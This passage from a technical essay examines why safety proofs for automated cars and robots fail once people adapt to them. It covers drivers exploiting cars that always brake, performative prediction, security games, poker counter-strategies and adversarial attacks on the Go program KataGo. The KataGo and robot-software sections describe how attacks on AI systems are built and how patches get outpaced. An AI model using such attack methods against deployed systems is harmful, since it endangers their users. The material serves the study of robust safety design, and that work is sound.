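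*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a robot moving among people. The robot starts each time step in a safe state and chooses a movement that is safe against everything the people nearby might do, except for actions whose total probability is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, the robot has at least a 99% chance of staying safe during that step, but over 100 steps this guarantees only a 37% chance of staying safe throughout. Keeping the risk over all 100 steps to one in a million requires a limit of about one in 100 million per step.

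These probabilities describe people who act according to an assumed distribution. That distribution can depend on how everyone has moved so far in the encounter, but not on what people learned about the robot beforehand.

### How far the bound moves

Let Q be the way people actually behave. The *total variation distance* d between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Harm is one such event, so

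probability of harm under Q ≤ ε + d

Small differences add up over an encounter. If two models differ by at most c at each step, their distance after n steps is at most 1 − (1 − c)^n, as Bian and Abate (2017) prove in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. The bound follows from running the two models side by side and matching their random outcomes as often as possible. As long as the runs still match, they diverge with probability at most c at each step, so they match for all n steps with probability at least (1 − c)^n.

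With a difference of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, d can reach 0.095. If the original proof limited the probability of harm to one in a million, the new limit is also about 0.095, which is 95,000 times higher. The change in behaviour is hard to notice in a single encounter. Bian and Abate show that someone who watches all 100 steps and guesses which of two equally likely models produced them will be right at most 55% of the time.

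d stays below one in a million only if the difference per step stays below about one in 100 million. To be 95% confident that a new behaviour is that rare, engineers would need to watch roughly 300 million steps without seeing it once.

The limit ε + d is a worst case, reached only if all the new behaviour is harmful. If pedestrians started walking on the left of the pavement instead of the right, d could be close to 1 without anybody getting hurt.

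A second bound depends on ratios instead of differences. If no behaviour is more than k times likelier than P says, the probability of each harmful behaviour grows by a factor of at most k, and so does their total:

probability of harm under Q ≤ kε

With k = 100, a limit of one in a million becomes one in 10,000. But k has to account for all the actions in an encounter. If each action can be 1.1 times likelier than the model predicts, a sequence of 100 actions can be 1.1^100, or about 13,800, times likelier, and the limit rises to 1.4%. The bound is also useless if people start doing something that is practically impossible under P.

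### Drivers who learn that the car always brakes

Quantal response shows how easily that can happen. Suppose a driver with λ = 2 considers a tight cut-in ahead of an automated car. The driver gains 1 if the car brakes and loses 15 if it doesn't, while staying in lane is worth 0. If the driver thinks the car will fail to brake with probability b, cutting in is worth

(1 − b) − 15b = 1 − 16b

A driver who knows nothing about the car might start with b = 1/2. If the driver learns by Laplace's rule of succession, b falls to 1 / (m + 2) after the driver has seen the car brake m times out of m.

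| Times the driver has seen the car brake | Believed chance that it won't | Value of cutting in | Probability of cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −7 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| 2 | 25% | −3 | 0.25% |
| 8 | 10% | −0.6 | 23% |
| 14 | 6.25% | 0 | 50% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 1 | 88% |

At first, cutting in is worse by 7 units, so its odds are exp(−14), less than one in a million, and a proof can ignore it. After 14 sightings, cutting in is as likely as not. Only the belief about the car has changed, as at Millard-Ball's crosswalk, while λ and the payoffs have stayed the same. By the last row, cutting in is about a million times more likely than the model predicts, so a bound of one in a million on its probability has risen to about 1.

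Refitting λ does not correct the model. If engineers keep the value of −7 and fit λ to drivers who now cut in 88% of the time, the best fit is λ = 0, which predicts 50%. The model would then treat well-informed drivers as if they chose at random. It would at least no longer neglect cut-ins, so a robot that lowers λ when people act unexpectedly gains some protection.

Some safe-planning methods ignore unlikely actions. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) drop every human action whose modelled probability is below a threshold, then treat the rest as equally possible. This protects the robot if it misjudges how likely each possibility in its model is, such as which of two places a person is walking to. But if a tight cut-in falls below the threshold under every possibility in the model, the robot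 will plan as if nobody could do it. Planning for everything a person is physically able to do would avoid this, but Bansal and colleagues consider it overly conservative.

A model can instead treat beliefs separately from rationality. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulated driver a rationality parameter and a belief about where the robot falls on a scale from assertive to defensive. The belief changes slowly over many encounters. A driver who thinks the robot is defensive cares more about getting ahead and less about keeping clear. A safety proof based on such a model needs an assumption about drivers' beliefs, which depend partly on how the robot drives.

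### When the assumption depends on the system

Let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, and let R(π) be how people behave in response to it. To show that the system is safe, engineers have to prove both that π is safe if people satisfy the behavioural assumption and that R(π) satisfies it. Data from ordinary traffic, or from last year's car, record how people respond to a different policy, so they can support the second claim only for that policy.

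Robert Lucas made this point about government policy in 1976, and economists call it the *Lucas critique*. Firms and workers base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a relationship found in past data can fail when the policy changes. For example, unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher, and some economists inferred that a government could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But once firms and workers expect higher inflation, they decide differently, and the relationship no longer holds.

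Economists responded by building models from people's tastes and the available technology, hoping these inputs would stay the same under any policy. In the cut-in example, λ and the driver's payoffs play this role. An engineer who knew them could work out what drivers will believe about a car that always brakes and correctly predict that 88% of experienced drivers will cut in.

This works only if λ and the payoffs are stable, and Compte's work gives reason to expect λ to rise with experience. It also assumes that drivers have finished learning. A driver who has seen the car brake eight times cuts in 23% of the time, which is far from both the old prediction and the new one.

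The problem also affects methods that don't rely on a formula for human behaviour. *Conformal prediction* uses recorded encounters to measure how far people stray from their predicted paths, then adds a margin around each new prediction wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those deviations. The method works for any distribution of behaviour, but its basic form requires new encounters to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. If the car uses the margin to plan its route, people may react to the new route, and the recordings would then no longer represent how they behave.

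In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues simulated this with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car kept a safety margin that was meant to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of encounters. When the margin was based on old recordings, the share of encounters in which it did so fell to nearly zero. When the car measured the margin again after each change of policy, the share also fell to nearly zero at first, but it recovered once the policy settled.

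In such a case d is close to 0.9 or more, so ε + d guarantees almost nothing. But a false premise does not by itself show that the car was dangerous. This pedestrian left the predicted path by moving away from the car, whereas drivers who have learned to exploit a car move towards it.

### Refitting the model until it stops changing

Engineers can respond to adaptation by collecting new data and refitting the model, but the refitted model changes the system's behaviour, and people may react again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies when this process ends. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that appear once the system uses it, so refitting it returns the same model.

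Suppose a car drives more defensively when it expects more cut-ins, and drivers exploit this. If the car's model predicts that a share θ of drivers will cut in, the share who actually do is 0.1 + θ/2. The first model is based on ordinary traffic, where 2% of drivers cut in. For each version of the car, engineers prove that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if that version's model is right.

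| Version of the car | Predicted share | Actual share | Limit on harm from ε + d | Limit on harm from kε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 11% | 9% | 5.5 in a million |
| Second | 11% | 15.5% | 4.5% | 1.4 in a million |
| Third | 15.5% | 17.8% | 2.3% | 1.1 in a million |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Under the first bound, the proof guarantees almost nothing for a long time, because d takes 17 refits to fall below one in a million. Engineers would also need roughly 160 billion encounters to measure a share to that accuracy. Under the second bound, a single refit almost restores the guarantee, because 15.5% is only 1.4 times 11%.

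The second bound is more useful here, but the example makes it look better than it is by assuming that drivers cut in more often but otherwise exactly as before. If they also cut in more tightly, k is the ratio for the tightest cut-ins, which may be too rare in the old data for anyone to estimate k.

The errors in the table shrink because drivers react only half as strongly as the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

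s < γ / β

Here s is the *sensitivity*, the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss function that the engineers minimise when they fit the model, and β limits how quickly that function's slope can change. With squared errors, as in the example, γ and β are equal, so refitting converges if drivers react less than one for one. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), standard convergence results require the reaction to be small relative to the curvature.

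If the condition fails, refitting may make things steadily worse. Suppose the actual share is 0.1 + θ, up to a maximum of 1. Each refit then raises the prediction by ten percentage points until every driver cuts in front of the car. The model is then stable and perfectly accurate, even though this is a bad outcome for the car. Perdomo and colleagues stress that a stable model need not be the best one, though they show that the two are close when people react mildly and the loss function is suitably curved. However, "best" here means having the smallest prediction error, which doesn't measure how well the car drives.

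Refitting can also cycle forever, as in this traffic version of one of their examples. If the model predicts that at least half of drivers will cut in, the car closes its gaps and nobody cuts in. If it predicts fewer, the car leaves room and everybody does. The refitted predictions alternate between 0% and 100%, and no stable model exists.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) applies the theory to motion planning with conformal prediction. The robot sets its safety margin from recorded prediction errors, the margin changes how people move, and their movement changes the errors. The process settles if the sensitivity of the margin to people's behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of their behaviour to the margin, is below 1. Binny and Dixit consider this condition plausible when the robot's plans vary smoothly, without abrupt switching.

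Drivers deciding whether to cut in don't always respond that smoothly. In the earlier example, when a driver thinks there is about a 6% chance that the car won't brake, lowering that estimate by one percentage point makes a cut-in eight percentage points more likely. A small change in how the car drives could then produce a large change in traffic.

Two recent papers drop the assumption that people react smoothly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves stability however people react, provided the system may choose at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) presents a method that needs exponentially fewer trial deployments. In the earlier example that never settled, the car could predict 50% half the time and just under 50% the other half. Nobody cuts in under the first prediction and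 everybody does under the second, so no single prediction fits the combined data better.

Such a mixture is accurate only on average. When the car leaves room, twice as many drivers cut in as it predicted. By the ratio bound, harm could at most double, which may be tolerable, but the original guarantee doesn't hold for every trip.

All these results share a more serious limitation. The theory of performative prediction lets people's behaviour depend on the system, but Perdomo and colleagues assume that the way people react stays fixed, so that the same model deployed on two different dates produces the same behaviour. This assumption fails while people are still learning. In experiments by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers changed how they treated an automated car although its program had not changed. A model that is stable in January may be wrong in June because drivers have had five more months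 to study the car.

### A guarantee for learned models of attackers

A theorem about security patrols rests on the same kind of assumption. In *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015) ask how many recorded attacks a defender needs before it can rely on a learned model of the attackers. They represent attackers by a *response function* q(x), which gives the probability of an attack on each target when the defender's coverage plan is x. They do not assume attackers are rational.

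Their result is a *PAC* guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the learned model's expected error is less than α above that of the best model of the same type. For a generalised form of SUQR, the number of attacks needed grows in proportion to

(1/α²) × (log(1/δ) + T·log(T/α))

where T is the number of targets. Ten times the accuracy takes at least 100 times as many attacks, while twice as many targets takes only a little more than twice as many. Sinha and colleagues also analyse a far more flexible model, which assumes only that attackers' choices change gradually with coverage. The number of attacks it needs grows faster than exponentially with the number of targets.

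The learned model's accuracy limits how much payoff the defender can lose by planning with it. Let ε* measure how far the best model of this type is from the truth, and let Δ be the cube root of α + ε*. If payoffs are no larger than 1, the defender loses at most about 2.8 × Δ compared with the best possible payoff, plus some terms that are small if the data cover the right plans. When α + ε* = 0.001, Δ is 0.1 and the loss is at most about 0.28 plus those terms. Halving the 0.28 requires reducing α + ε* to an eighth, which takes at least 64 times as many attacks.

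The data have to include plans close to the actual best plan and plans close to the one the model recommends. Otherwise, a model can accurately predict attacks under the plans rangers have used and still recommend a poor new one. Sinha and colleagues offer this explanation for why accurate models had produced bad patrols, and it also fits the poor second round in Kar and colleagues' poaching game. Sinha's team advises collecting data on attacks against many different plans rather than on many attacks against a few.

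The theorem covers attackers who react to the patrols, since q(x) depends on the defender's plan, but not attackers whose way of reacting changes. It assumes that the recorded attacks are independent draws from one fixed distribution and that future attackers will follow the same response function. Suppose poachers learn the rangers' habits, and their attack probabilities under the same plan shift by a total of 0.2. That shift can add up to another 0.2 to the defender's loss, and collecting more of the old data would not reduce this addition. An attacker who feigns also breaks the independence assumption by choosing each attack for its effect on the model.

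The need for data makes this worse. Sinha and colleagues tested their methods on records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which contained 655 poaching attacks from 2012 across 2,423 one-kilometre squares. The error of the standard SUQR model was 1.8 even when it only had to predict whether poachers would attack a square. Sinha and colleagues estimated that two more years of data would reduce this to 1.64. Both figures make Δ greater than 1, so the payoff guarantee rules out no outcome. Poachers could also change their habits during those two years, so the old and new records might not describe the same response function.

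### Safety without progress

A proof doesn't need to predict how likely each behaviour is if it allows for the worst case within a set of permitted behaviours, as the RSS braking rule does. Such a proof still holds after people adapt, as long as their behaviour stays within that set.

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) writes assumptions of this kind as a contract, under which other road users will not make a collision inevitable and will often, but not always, follow the law. A driver who cuts in every morning still keeps to both terms if the car has room to brake each time.

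But these proofs establish only a *safety property* (something bad never happens), not a *progress property* (the task eventually gets done). A car that never leaves its garage has only the first. Timber Hill's program could likewise have avoided all its losses by never offering to trade.

Progress usually depends on what people choose to do, so adaptation can affect it even when safety is secure. Bian and Abate's bound applies to any property with a time limit, including "the car gets through the junction within 100 steps". If the model puts this probability at 99%, a difference of 0.001 per step between the model and people's actual behaviour reduces the guaranteed probability to 89%, and a difference of 0.01 reduces it to 36%. The car that yields at a busy crosswalk loses progress this way but stays just as safe.

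Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rules of the Road* that RSS does not guarantee progress, and show what it takes to prove both safety and progress. In their model, every vehicle always keeps enough room to brake to a stop. Vehicles further ahead decide first, and when a lane change conflicts with another vehicle's plan, the vehicles involved compare tokens to settle which has priority. Cai and colleagues prove that no vehicles collide, whatever the traffic, and that every vehicle eventually reaches its destination if traffic is sparse.

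Both proofs require every vehicle to follow the protocol and to know what nearby vehicles intend to do. Human drivers don't announce their intentions or carry tokens, and a driver who has learned that the other car will stop has little reason to let it go first.

A company is unlikely to keep a car on the road if it is safe but seldom reaches its destination. To fix this, its engineers can shorten the gaps the car keeps or let it count on other people to slow down. Either change makes the safety proof depend again on an assumption about what people will choose to do.

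## Guarantees that allow for adaptation, and what they cost

Engineers usually have to assume something about how people behave. They can look for an assumption that people are less likely to break as they gain experience, or a design that loses less when the assumption fails. Both options have a drawback, usually a slower robot or a smaller profit against ordinary opponents.

### Braking for a cut-in

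The RSS braking rule sets limits on other drivers' braking and ignores their motives, so drivers don't break its assumptions just by learning how the car works. For two cars that both travel at 72 km/h (20 m/s), Intel's suggested values give a required gap of

20 + 1.75 + 69.0 − 25 = 65.8 metres

Suppose a driver moves into this gap at 65 km/h, 30 metres ahead of the automated car. The required gap rises to 70.5 metres because the new vehicle is slower and could stop in a shorter distance. If the automated car holds its speed for its one-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it restores a safe gap after about 1.7 seconds of braking. By then it has slowed to 48 km/h.

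The single-lane proof assumes the gap is safe at the start, so it doesn't cover the automated car until the gap is safe again. If the driver braked at 8 m/s² right after moving over, the automated car would have to brake at 6.6 m/s² to avoid a collision, well above the 4 m/s² that the rule guarantees.

The full version of RSS deals with cut-ins by adding a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the distance that became unsafe last determines how they must respond. A driver who cuts in this tightly is already too close lengthwise, so they must stop moving sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide on a multi-lane road if everyone follows these rules. If the driver moves over anyway, they are responsible, but the automated car must still take evasive action by slowing down, provided it can do so without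 causing another accident.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as permitting assertive driving but requiring everyone to avoid aggressive driving, and calls the line between the two a social matter. A driver who knows the car will always take evasive action can therefore gain by crossing that line.

No car could promise more than this without assuming something about others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by traffic on a highway, which can do nothing to stop the others from hitting it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that RSS prevents lengthwise collisions. The theorem prover rules out errors in the reasoning, but the proof still assumes limits on how other drivers behave. The paper also turns the verified model into code that keeps the guarantee, and derives monitors that measure whether simulated cars stay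 within the model.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

IEEE 2846-2022, a standard from the professional engineering association IEEE, covers these limits. It lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers of safety models must consider.

IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) discusses whether a car should allow for a pedestrian who could jump sideways into the road at any moment, or only for movements that are reasonably foreseeable from experience. A pedestrian who covers the last metre to the car's path in half a second is in front of the car before its one-second response time is over, so no amount of braking would help. To allow for every such jump, the car would have to stay further from the kerb or hardly move.

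But most experience with pedestrians comes from streets full of human drivers. It can be a poor guide to how people treat a car that always stops, as at Millard-Ball's crosswalk, and readers could not tell from the standard's wording that a limit was out of date.

IEEE (2024) has also published a guide to choosing values for the assumptions, updating them as a traffic situation develops, and checking the choice against the safety model's output. According to IEEE, an amendment, 2846a-2025, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. These additions are useful, but updating a limit during an encounter is different from updating it after drivers have had a year to get used to the car. The amendment came three years after the standard, while drivers may need only a dozen or so encounters to learn that a car always brakes.

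### Checking the model against the person

A robot can start from a probabilistic model and check whether the person it meets fits it. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, the robot keeps a weight for each of about ten values of β, its confidence in the model. After each of the person's actions, it computes

new weight of β ∝ old weight of β × P(action | β)

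and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Values of β that predicted the action well gain weight.

Suppose the robot considers only β = 0 and β = 5 and gives them equal weight at first. At each step, the person can walk straight or swerve into the robot's path, and the model assigns walking straight a value 1 higher than swerving. The probability of walking straight is 50% if β = 0 and 99.3% if β = 5. After the person walks straight for ten steps, β = 5 has 99.9% of the weight, and the robot estimates a 0.7% chance of a swerve at the next step.

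The researchers let their robot follow any plan with an estimated collision probability below 1%. In this example, the robot would now accept a path on which a swerve means a collision. Someone who wants to startle it or make it crash only has to walk straight for ten steps and then swerve. The robot remains confident after one swerve, with 93% of the weight still on β = 5. A second swerve lowers that to 15%.

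The actual method limits this problem. Between observations, it moves the weights slightly towards equality, so older actions count for less. If they move a tenth of the way each time, the estimated chance of a swerve in the example never falls below 5%, and a single swerve moves 89% of the weight to β = 0. But a robot with a 1% limit then has to keep out of reach of everybody, including the great majority who would never have swerved.

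The planner also underestimates risk because, to save time, it uses the collision probability at a path's most dangerous moment as the probability for the whole path, which is the lowest the total could be. The researchers argue that this is acceptable because the robot keeps replanning and can change course when the risk rises. Replanning works when someone gradually drifts off the predicted path, but not when someone follows it until the robot has no time to turn.

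The check seems to have little downside with ordinary people. Sixteen people walked 48 paths, which the researchers replayed to a simulated quadcopter. When people walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about, the robot that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. It also arrived sooner than robots with a fixed high or low β. Because the paths were recordings, nobody could react to the robot, which matches the model's assumption that people don't.

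### Planning for someone who hides their intentions

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the deceiver in the safety calculation. In its main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or the rider of a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. Each type can move only at certain speeds and in certain directions. The car starts with a probability for each type and updates these probabilities as the person moves.

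For every combination of positions and beliefs, the calculation determines whether the car can still reach its goal safely if the person always makes the most harmful permitted move, taking into account how each move will change the car's beliefs. The person can therefore act ambiguously to exploit the car's uncertainty later, and the car can move in a way that forces the person to reveal their type. In one simulation, the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway movements for over four seconds. The car then steered left, which prompted the person to make a movement only a pedestrian could make, and the car passed safely on the other side.

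The guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the *inference hypothesis*, the assumption that whatever the person does next will fit at least one type to which the car currently gives a probability of ε or more. For example, if a car starts out nearly certain that people don't cross highways, it must have detected enough warning signs by the time somebody does. Setting ε to zero removes the assumption, and the car then guards against every type all the time.

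The researchers compared four planning methods in 1,000 simulated crossings, with ε = 20%. They also tested cases where people broke the assumption by acting like a type to which the car assigned a probability as low as 5%.

| How the car plans | Failures when the assumption holds | Failures when it doesn't | Average time when it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the likeliest type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
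| Ignores unlikely types for now | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Guards against both types | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Allows for deception | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |

The car that allows for deception takes a quarter less time than the fully cautious car, but about one crossing in 30 fails if the assumption is false. The time saved justifies that risk for a delivery robot that might bump into somebody's shin, but not for a car.

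In a more realistic version with nine possible destinations, the exact calculation was too large, so the researchers trained the car and its opponent by trial and error. This left them without a proof. The car failed in 5.7% of trials against an opponent that kept to the inference hypothesis, and in 36.4% when the opponent could ignore it. The fully cautious car failed in 22.3% and 8.1% of these trials respectively, and in about 84% it either failed or ran out of time. Since an exact worst-case plan would not have collided from a safe start, the approximation must account for many of the failures. Against people who walked towards a goal with some random error, the car that allowed for deception failed 0.5% of the time.

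An adapting person can look for the moves to which the car assigns the lowest probability. The gap between 5.7% and 36.4% shows how much an opponent who has trained against the car can gain from such a move.

### Relying on the model only part of the time

A player can exploit a model of its opponent and still limit what it loses if the model is wrong. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) presented a way to do this for two-player zero-sum games in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* and tested it on poker. The player imagines an opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise does whatever hurts the player most. The player's equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called a *restricted Nash response*. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0, which in a zero-sum game is also a maximin strategy, and a best response to the model when p = 1.

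A strategy's *exploitability* is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy against an opponent who knows it. Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable. If another strategy did better against the model without being more exploitable, it would also do better in the modified game, so the response would not be an equilibrium strategy there.

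They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. For each modelled program, they computed a best response and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100. The table shows how each response did against the program it was meant to beat, and on average against all eight programs tested.

| Modelled program | Best response, against it | Best response, on average | Restricted response, against it | Restricted response, on average |
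|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |

A near-equilibrium program, which used no model, averaged 56. The best responses won a lot from the opponent they were built for and lost to almost everyone else. The restricted responses gave up about 30% to 70% of that gain, but all four had a positive average.

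The possible gain and loss from this trade depend on the game. In the earlier patrol example, with targets worth 5 and 4, the defender's maximin plan guards the first target 5/9 of the time and loses 2.22 per attack. Guarding it 68% of the time lowers the loss to a random attacker by 0.06, to 2.16, but raises the loss to an informed attacker by 0.50, to 2.72. MATCH, the patrol algorithm that limits how much the defender loses when attackers make mistakes, involves the same kind of choice.

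An adapting poker opponent can take up to the full 100 thousandths of a small bet on every hand. Chance makes the loss hard to notice. According to Johanson and colleagues, a player with an advantage of 10 thousandths per hand needs over a million hands to be 95% sure of being ahead. By the same arithmetic, an advantage of 100 takes about 10,000 hands to show, by which time the opponent has won about 1,000 small bets.

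The method also needs a lot of data. Johanson and colleagues usually built their models from five million hands, though one million gave reasonable results. Even a million is over a thousand times the number of attacks in the Ugandan poaching records. Johanson and Bowling's follow-up paper, *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, addresses inaccurate or incomplete information about the opponent.

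*Safe Opponent Exploitation*, by Ganzfried and Sandholm, shows that a player in a repeated zero-sum game can sometimes exploit an opponent without falling below the equilibrium result on average over the whole match. The player does this by risking only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. Suppose the patrol game had a third target worth 1, which the maximin plan leaves unguarded. If the attacker chooses it, the defender loses 1 instead of 2.22 and can risk the 1.22 difference on exploiting the attacker later. An attacker who feigns carelessness can therefore win back no more, on average, than it has already given up. With only two targets, the attacker gets 2.22 on average from either one under the maximin plan, so it can't make a mistake and the defender never has anything to risk.

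These guarantees suit poker and some security problems better than traffic. Traffic isn't a zero-sum game, so the worst-case opponent may be one who would also suffer badly. A car that protected itself against drivers who want to crash would give up a great deal to guard against very few people.

### Assuming a fixed law of adaptation

Some methods let people react to the system but assume that the law governing their reactions stays the same. Sagheb and colleagues' model of a changing driver is one example. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use such an assumption to keep a safety margin valid each time a car changes its plan. They found that remeasuring the margin after each change isn't enough, because people may react to the next plan before anyone has measured their reaction to it.

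Their method adds an allowance for that reaction. They assume that a change in the plan can shift people's paths by at most a constant B times the size of the change, so the margin for the next plan must be at least

measured deviation + B × change in the plan

The change in the plan depends on the new margin, which the planner doesn't have yet. If changing the margin by one metre shifts people's paths by at most κ metres through its effect on the plan, the smallest safe new margin is

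(measured deviation + κ × old margin) / (1 + κ)

when the measured deviation is smaller than the old margin. In a simulation with six quadcopters, κ was 0.6, the initial margin was 8 metres and the measured deviation was about 1.31 metres. The new margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6, or 3.82 metres. After four more updates it was down to about one metre, and it contained the other quadcopters' paths more than 90% of the time throughout.

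The method starts out overcautious, because the planner needs an initial margin that is already safe, and it takes many trials. The researchers recorded 200 flights for each update. In their simulation with a car and a pedestrian, each update used 1,000 encounters. The margin settled at about 0.78 metres, compared with 0.54 for methods that kept using old measurements. The car therefore had to leave more room, but the margin contained the pedestrian's path as often as promised.

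The quadcopter test is weaker evidence than it looks. The theorem's guarantee that the margin will settle applies only if κ is below 1/3, so it doesn't explain why the margin settled in the test, where κ was 0.6. The other quadcopters had trained to avoid collisions with vehicles like themselves, and none of the four methods tested had any collisions.

As with performative prediction, the assumption fails while people are still learning, and the formula adds no allowance for this when the plan stays the same. A pedestrian could also mislead the car by staying on the predicted path while it measures deviations, then leaving the path once the margin has shrunk. Committing to a policy in advance, as Gan and colleagues propose for patrols, would deter only pedestrians who knew the policy.

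### Patching after each exploit

Developers can also wait for an exploit to appear and train the system against it. Researchers have tested this approach unusually thoroughly in Go, the board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo, which plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself, so its training contained a kind of behaviour model in which the opponent plays as KataGo does.

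In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of games, even though it did not play Go well. In its best-known attack, it led KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then captured the whole ring. Human experts could learn this *cyclic attack* and use it without a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The new version never lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against this version and its successors. They also ran nine rounds of training in which the defender trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved defender. The table shows some of the results. A *visit*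 is one step of KataGo's search through possible moves, and 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

| Version of KataGo | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker in the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
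| After nine rounds | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the new cyclic attack to the training data in February 2024, but the May version lost to a cyclic attack with a larger ring.

Patching helped against known attacks. In the nine-round contest, each defender that searched at least 16 visits usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones. Attacks also became harder. The new cyclic attack on the December version won only 27% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. But attackers still needed much less computation than the defender. The last attacker in the contest used 26% as much as the defender it faced, and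 the newly trained one used less than 5%.

Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and cyclic attacks beat that too. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that only meets opponents like itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. To a human, the successful variants of the attack look much alike and are equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule.

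Nine rounds aren't enough to show that patching never ends. Still, Go should favour the defender, since the rules limit what an attacker can do and playing well doesn't require giving up any safety. But the attackers could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo and query its network about any position, which few road users can do with an automated car. However, every car in a fleet may run the same software, and people can tell each other what works.

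In an experiment from October 2026, AI coding agents attacked and defended robot software for eight generations. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) used a simulated car on a 60-metre route and a simulated humanoid on a three-metre walk, with five attackers against one defender in each generation. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers began to target the newest defence itself. The researchers ran the contest only once for each robot, so it's hard to say how typical this is. But the result points to a drawback that the Go experiments could not show, because each patch to ordinary software can add something new to attack.

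Patching also makes safety harder to demonstrate by testing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a death rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. A proof about a separate braking rule can still hold after a patch to the prediction software, since the rule doesn't use the predictions. This is a strong reason to keep the part that guarantees safety small and to patch only the part that helps the car make progress.

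### Making the assumption true

Governments and operators can change what people are able or willing to do, rather than changing the system. If regulators set the RSS limits, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose, a driver who brakes harder than the limit would be responsible for an accident.

Assigning responsibility for accidents does little to stop exploitation, however. A driver who cuts in front of an automated car because it will brake expects no accident, and usually there isn't one. To deter this driver, the law would have to punish the cut-in itself.

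Experienced drivers in the earlier example cut in tightly 88% of the time, and reducing this to one time in a million would take an expected penalty of about 7.9 times what they gain. The fine would have to be about 790 times the gain if the police catch one offender in 100, but only about 16 times if recordings from automated cars lead to a fine in half of all cases. The cars' own cameras could therefore make enforcement practical without extreme fines, but this would involve a great deal of surveillance. The calculation also relies on another behavioural assumption, that drivers know the odds of a fine and weigh them correctly.

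The law can't easily forbid every way of taking advantage of a system, as the pedestrian with the right of way and the acquittal of the Oslo traders show.

Physical limits work regardless of people's beliefs or motives. A fence keeps pedestrians off the road whether or not they know that cars would stop for them. A broker's limit on each customer's orders works the same way. But pedestrians can walk to the end of the fence, and customers can use several brokers.

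Some assumptions would be harmful to enforce. Carmakers could weaken the brakes of cars that can reach 12 m/s² so that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². The RSS formula would then hold for every car ahead, but one of these cars travelling at 50 km/h would need four more metres to stop for a child.
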